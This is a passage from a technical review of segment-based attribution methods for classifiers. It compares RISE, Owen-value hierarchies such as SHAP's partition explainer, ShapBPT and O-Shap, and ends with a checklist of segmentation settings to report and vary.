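A harder problem arises when all the features interact. For a model that multiplies three features, Shapley Sets returns one score for all three, which Sivill and Flach say is not useful as an explanation, although it does reveal something about the model. An image classifier could well produce the same result, with one segment covering the whole image. Raising ε makes the groups smaller by ignoring some interactions, but those interactions still cross the group borders and bring back some of the disagreement between segmentations.

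The choice of output can create some of these interactions. Suppose a classifier's internal score is 0 for a blank image, and two segments each add 2. A logistic function turns the internal scores 0, 2 and 4 into probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The two segments are additive in the internal score but have an interaction of −0.28 in the probability. Explaining the internal score avoids this interaction, but not those that arise inside the network.

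### Averaging over many segmentations

RISE avoids relying on one fixed grid by shifting each of its smooth masks by a random distance of up to one cell. It then multiplies the image by the mask and runs the model. The score of pixel p is

$$s_p=\frac{1}{N\bar m}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x\odot m^{(j)})\,m_p^{(j)}$$

where N is the number of masks, m_p is how visible pixel p is in a mask, and m̄ is the average visibility. A pixel scores high if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

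An additive model shows what the averaging does. Suppose point q contributes c_q, the masks have sharp borders, and each segment is visible half the time. With enough masks, the score of point p exceeds the average output by

$$\tfrac12\sum_q c_q\,P(p\text{ and }q\text{ share a segment})$$

With one fixed grid, the probability that two points p and q fall in the same cell is either 0 or 1 and changes abruptly at each border. If the cells are w points wide and the grid shifts at random, the probability is 1 − |p − q|/w for points less than w apart and 0 otherwise. It then depends only on the distance between the points, so the grid's starting position no longer matters.

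The cell width still affects the ranking. In the earlier example of 20 time points, the first event was longer and the second was stronger per point, and moving a fixed grid reversed their ranking. With randomly shifted cells of four points, the first event always ranks higher, with a peak score of 0.30 against 0.22. With cells of one point, the second event ranks higher, at 0.125 against 0.10.

As Schlegel and Hänsch describe it, MFPP, a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues, samples and averages masks as RISE does, but replaces the grid cells with fragments from image segmentations at several scales. A border that appears at only one scale then affects only some of the masks. However, a strong colour edge can appear at every scale, and averaging does not remove it.

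Which event ranks first also depends on how many masks use each cell size. In the time-series example, if half of the masks use four-point cells and half use one-point cells, the first event scores higher (0.20 against 0.17). If nine tenths use one-point cells, the second event scores higher (0.13 against 0.12). Averaging over scales therefore avoids choosing a single size but still requires choosing how often to use each one.

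There is little direct evidence of how much random shifts help. Pihlgren and Främling measured a benefit from smooth masks but kept the grid in place. In a later comparison of seven methods on ResNet-50, RISE had the lowest overlap with marked objects (0.13) and took 5.8 seconds per image. But overlap does not measure faithfulness, and broad averaged maps tend to spread beyond an object's outline.

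A researcher could also average LIME or KernelSHAP maps from several segmentations. Each segmentation would need enough masks for its own regression, so ten segmentations would take about ten times as many model runs as one. RISE can combine masks from thousands of different grids because it only computes averages and doesn't fit a regression. With either approach, the average doesn't show how much the segmentations disagree unless the researcher also reports the spread.

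### Keeping a hierarchy of segments

A hierarchy contains large segments, their parts and the parts of those parts. Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divide the score at each level so that the scores of the parts add up to the score of the segment above them. The large segments first receive Shapley values as groups. A second Shapley calculation then divides each group's value among its parts, with every other group either fully visible or fully hidden. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this additivity to divide each event's score among its features.

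The partition explainer in the SHAP library applies the idea to images. It cuts the picture in half along its longer side, then cuts each half again, and so on. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation for a region T with halves T₁ and T₂ as

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,T_1)$$

for a pixel i in T₁, where Q is everything visible outside T. The formula averages the pixel's score with T₂ hidden and its score with T₂ visible.

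Splitting every region to depth d takes about 2(4^d − 1)/3 model runs, which is 682 for 32 regions and 2,730 for 64. The explainer uses fewer runs by splitting the highest-scoring regions first and stopping when it reaches a set limit. Every pixel in an undivided region gets an equal share of that region's score. This search can miss effects that cancel. If one half of a region contributes 0.6 and the other −0.6, the region scores 0 and the explainer may never split it.

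Sampling is an alternative for hierarchies with many groups. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues randomly choose which other groups and which members of the same group are visible. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

Owen values make coarse and fine scores consistent within one tree, but different trees can still give different scores. The earlier three-pixel model, which needs a, b and c together, shows this:

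| Tree | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pixels | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a and b grouped, c separate | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a separate, b and c grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The scores in each row add up to 1, and the scores of grouped pixels add up to their group's score. Pixel c scores 1/2 in one tree and 1/4 in another, although the model treats all three pixels alike.

### Trees that follow the image or the model

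ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, replaces the partition explainer's rectangles with regions that follow the image's content. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest product of squared colour range, area and the square root of the perimeter. These merges form a tree, and ShapBPT computes Owen values from the top of the tree down.

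Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees using the same budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs, on tasks that included photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts. The image-based tree did better overall, but on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the tree of rectangles had a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score.

One test used an artificial model that outputs the visible share of a marked object. This model is additive, so any tree gives a region the correct total. The image-based tree still did better because it used the budget more efficiently, with regions that fit the object's outline after fewer splits. Better handling of interactions can't explain the advantage, since an additive model has none.

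The researchers also changed the merging rule on 100 photographs, with the same classifier and budget of 100 runs. Ignoring colour reduced the best overlap with the marked object by 24%, and ignoring the perimeter reduced it by 4%. The tree can therefore have a large effect on the map even when the Owen formula stays the same. Image-based trees are not always better, since rectangles outperformed them on the tissue images in *MorphoSHAP*.

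In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked explanations of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular tree in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangular tree was clearly significant, but its lead over LIME was not significant at the 5% level.

Owen values require a tree of regions that divide the image completely and fit inside one another. SAM's masks cannot serve directly as this tree because they overlap, leave gaps and have no fixed order of objects and parts. Rashid and colleagues leave converting them into a suitable tree to future work.

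*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the model to build the tree. It first divides the picture along detected edges, then runs the model on each region alone and merges neighbours that produce similar outputs. This is meant to ensure that if the model detects a dog in a small region, it also detects one in the larger region that contains it. The proof assumes that the output for a merged region is roughly the average of the outputs for its parts. This may not hold if the parts interact.

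Two regions can also produce similar outputs without interacting. In the dog example, the body alone and the lawn alone both leave the output at 0.1, while the head alone raises it to 0.4. If the body touches the lawn, O-Shap would merge them before joining the body to the head, although only the head and the body interact.

On ImageNet photographs, O-Shap overlapped more with the marked objects than ordinary SHAP did (0.34 against 0.28), but it matched bounding boxes less well (0.47 against 0.61). Zhou and colleagues compare their tree with rectangular and SLIC trees only through example heat maps, so they did not measure how much of the improvement comes from the tree.

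### What to state and what to vary

All of these methods still involve choices about segments, so an explanation needs a record of those choices. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. They ask researchers to state what counts as a feature, how they grouped features and whether they smoothed or rescaled the scores for display. Other items cover the replacement values, the sampling design, the number of samples, the random seeds and the variation between runs. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and both of its worked examples use single table columns or pixels, so they do not show how to report a segmentation.

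Stating the settings lets someone else reproduce the explanation, but it does not show how much the result depends on them. For segment-based explanations, it makes sense to change the main settings as well:

| Setting | What to state | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenter | Algorithm, version and settings | Another type with the same number of segments |
| Number of segments | The actual number for this input | Half and double, with enough masks for each |
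| Length or size | The range, and whether scores are divided by size | Equal against uneven segments |
| Offset | Where the grid starts and what happens at the edges | A shift of half a segment |
| Replacement | The value, and whether it depends on the segment | At least one other fixed value |
| Budget | Number of masks, seeds and variation between runs | More masks until repeated runs agree |

Changing one setting at a time keeps the number of model runs manageable. A baseline and six variations, each with five seeds and 1,000 masks, take 35,000 runs. Testing every combination of three options for each of the six settings would take more than 3.6 million. Changing one setting at a time can miss combined effects, such as a replacement value that causes problems only with large segments. If two settings seem likely to interact, the researcher can test them together.

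Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two explanations use the same output and the same type of feature before treating a difference between them as a real disagreement. Different segmentations have different features, so the researcher should choose a common region, such as the whole dog in a photo of a dog, and compare its total score in each explanation. This works best with Shapley values, which add up to the same total under every segmentation. If a segment crosses the region's border, the researcher has to divide its score, for example by area, and should report the rule used.

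A researcher can also test a claim about one region without segmenting the rest of the image. They run the model once with only that region hidden and once with only that region visible, then compare the outputs with those for the full and blank images, respectively. The average of the two effects is the region's Shapley value when everything else forms a single segment. This average depends on the region's outline and the replacement value, but not on borders elsewhere in the image.
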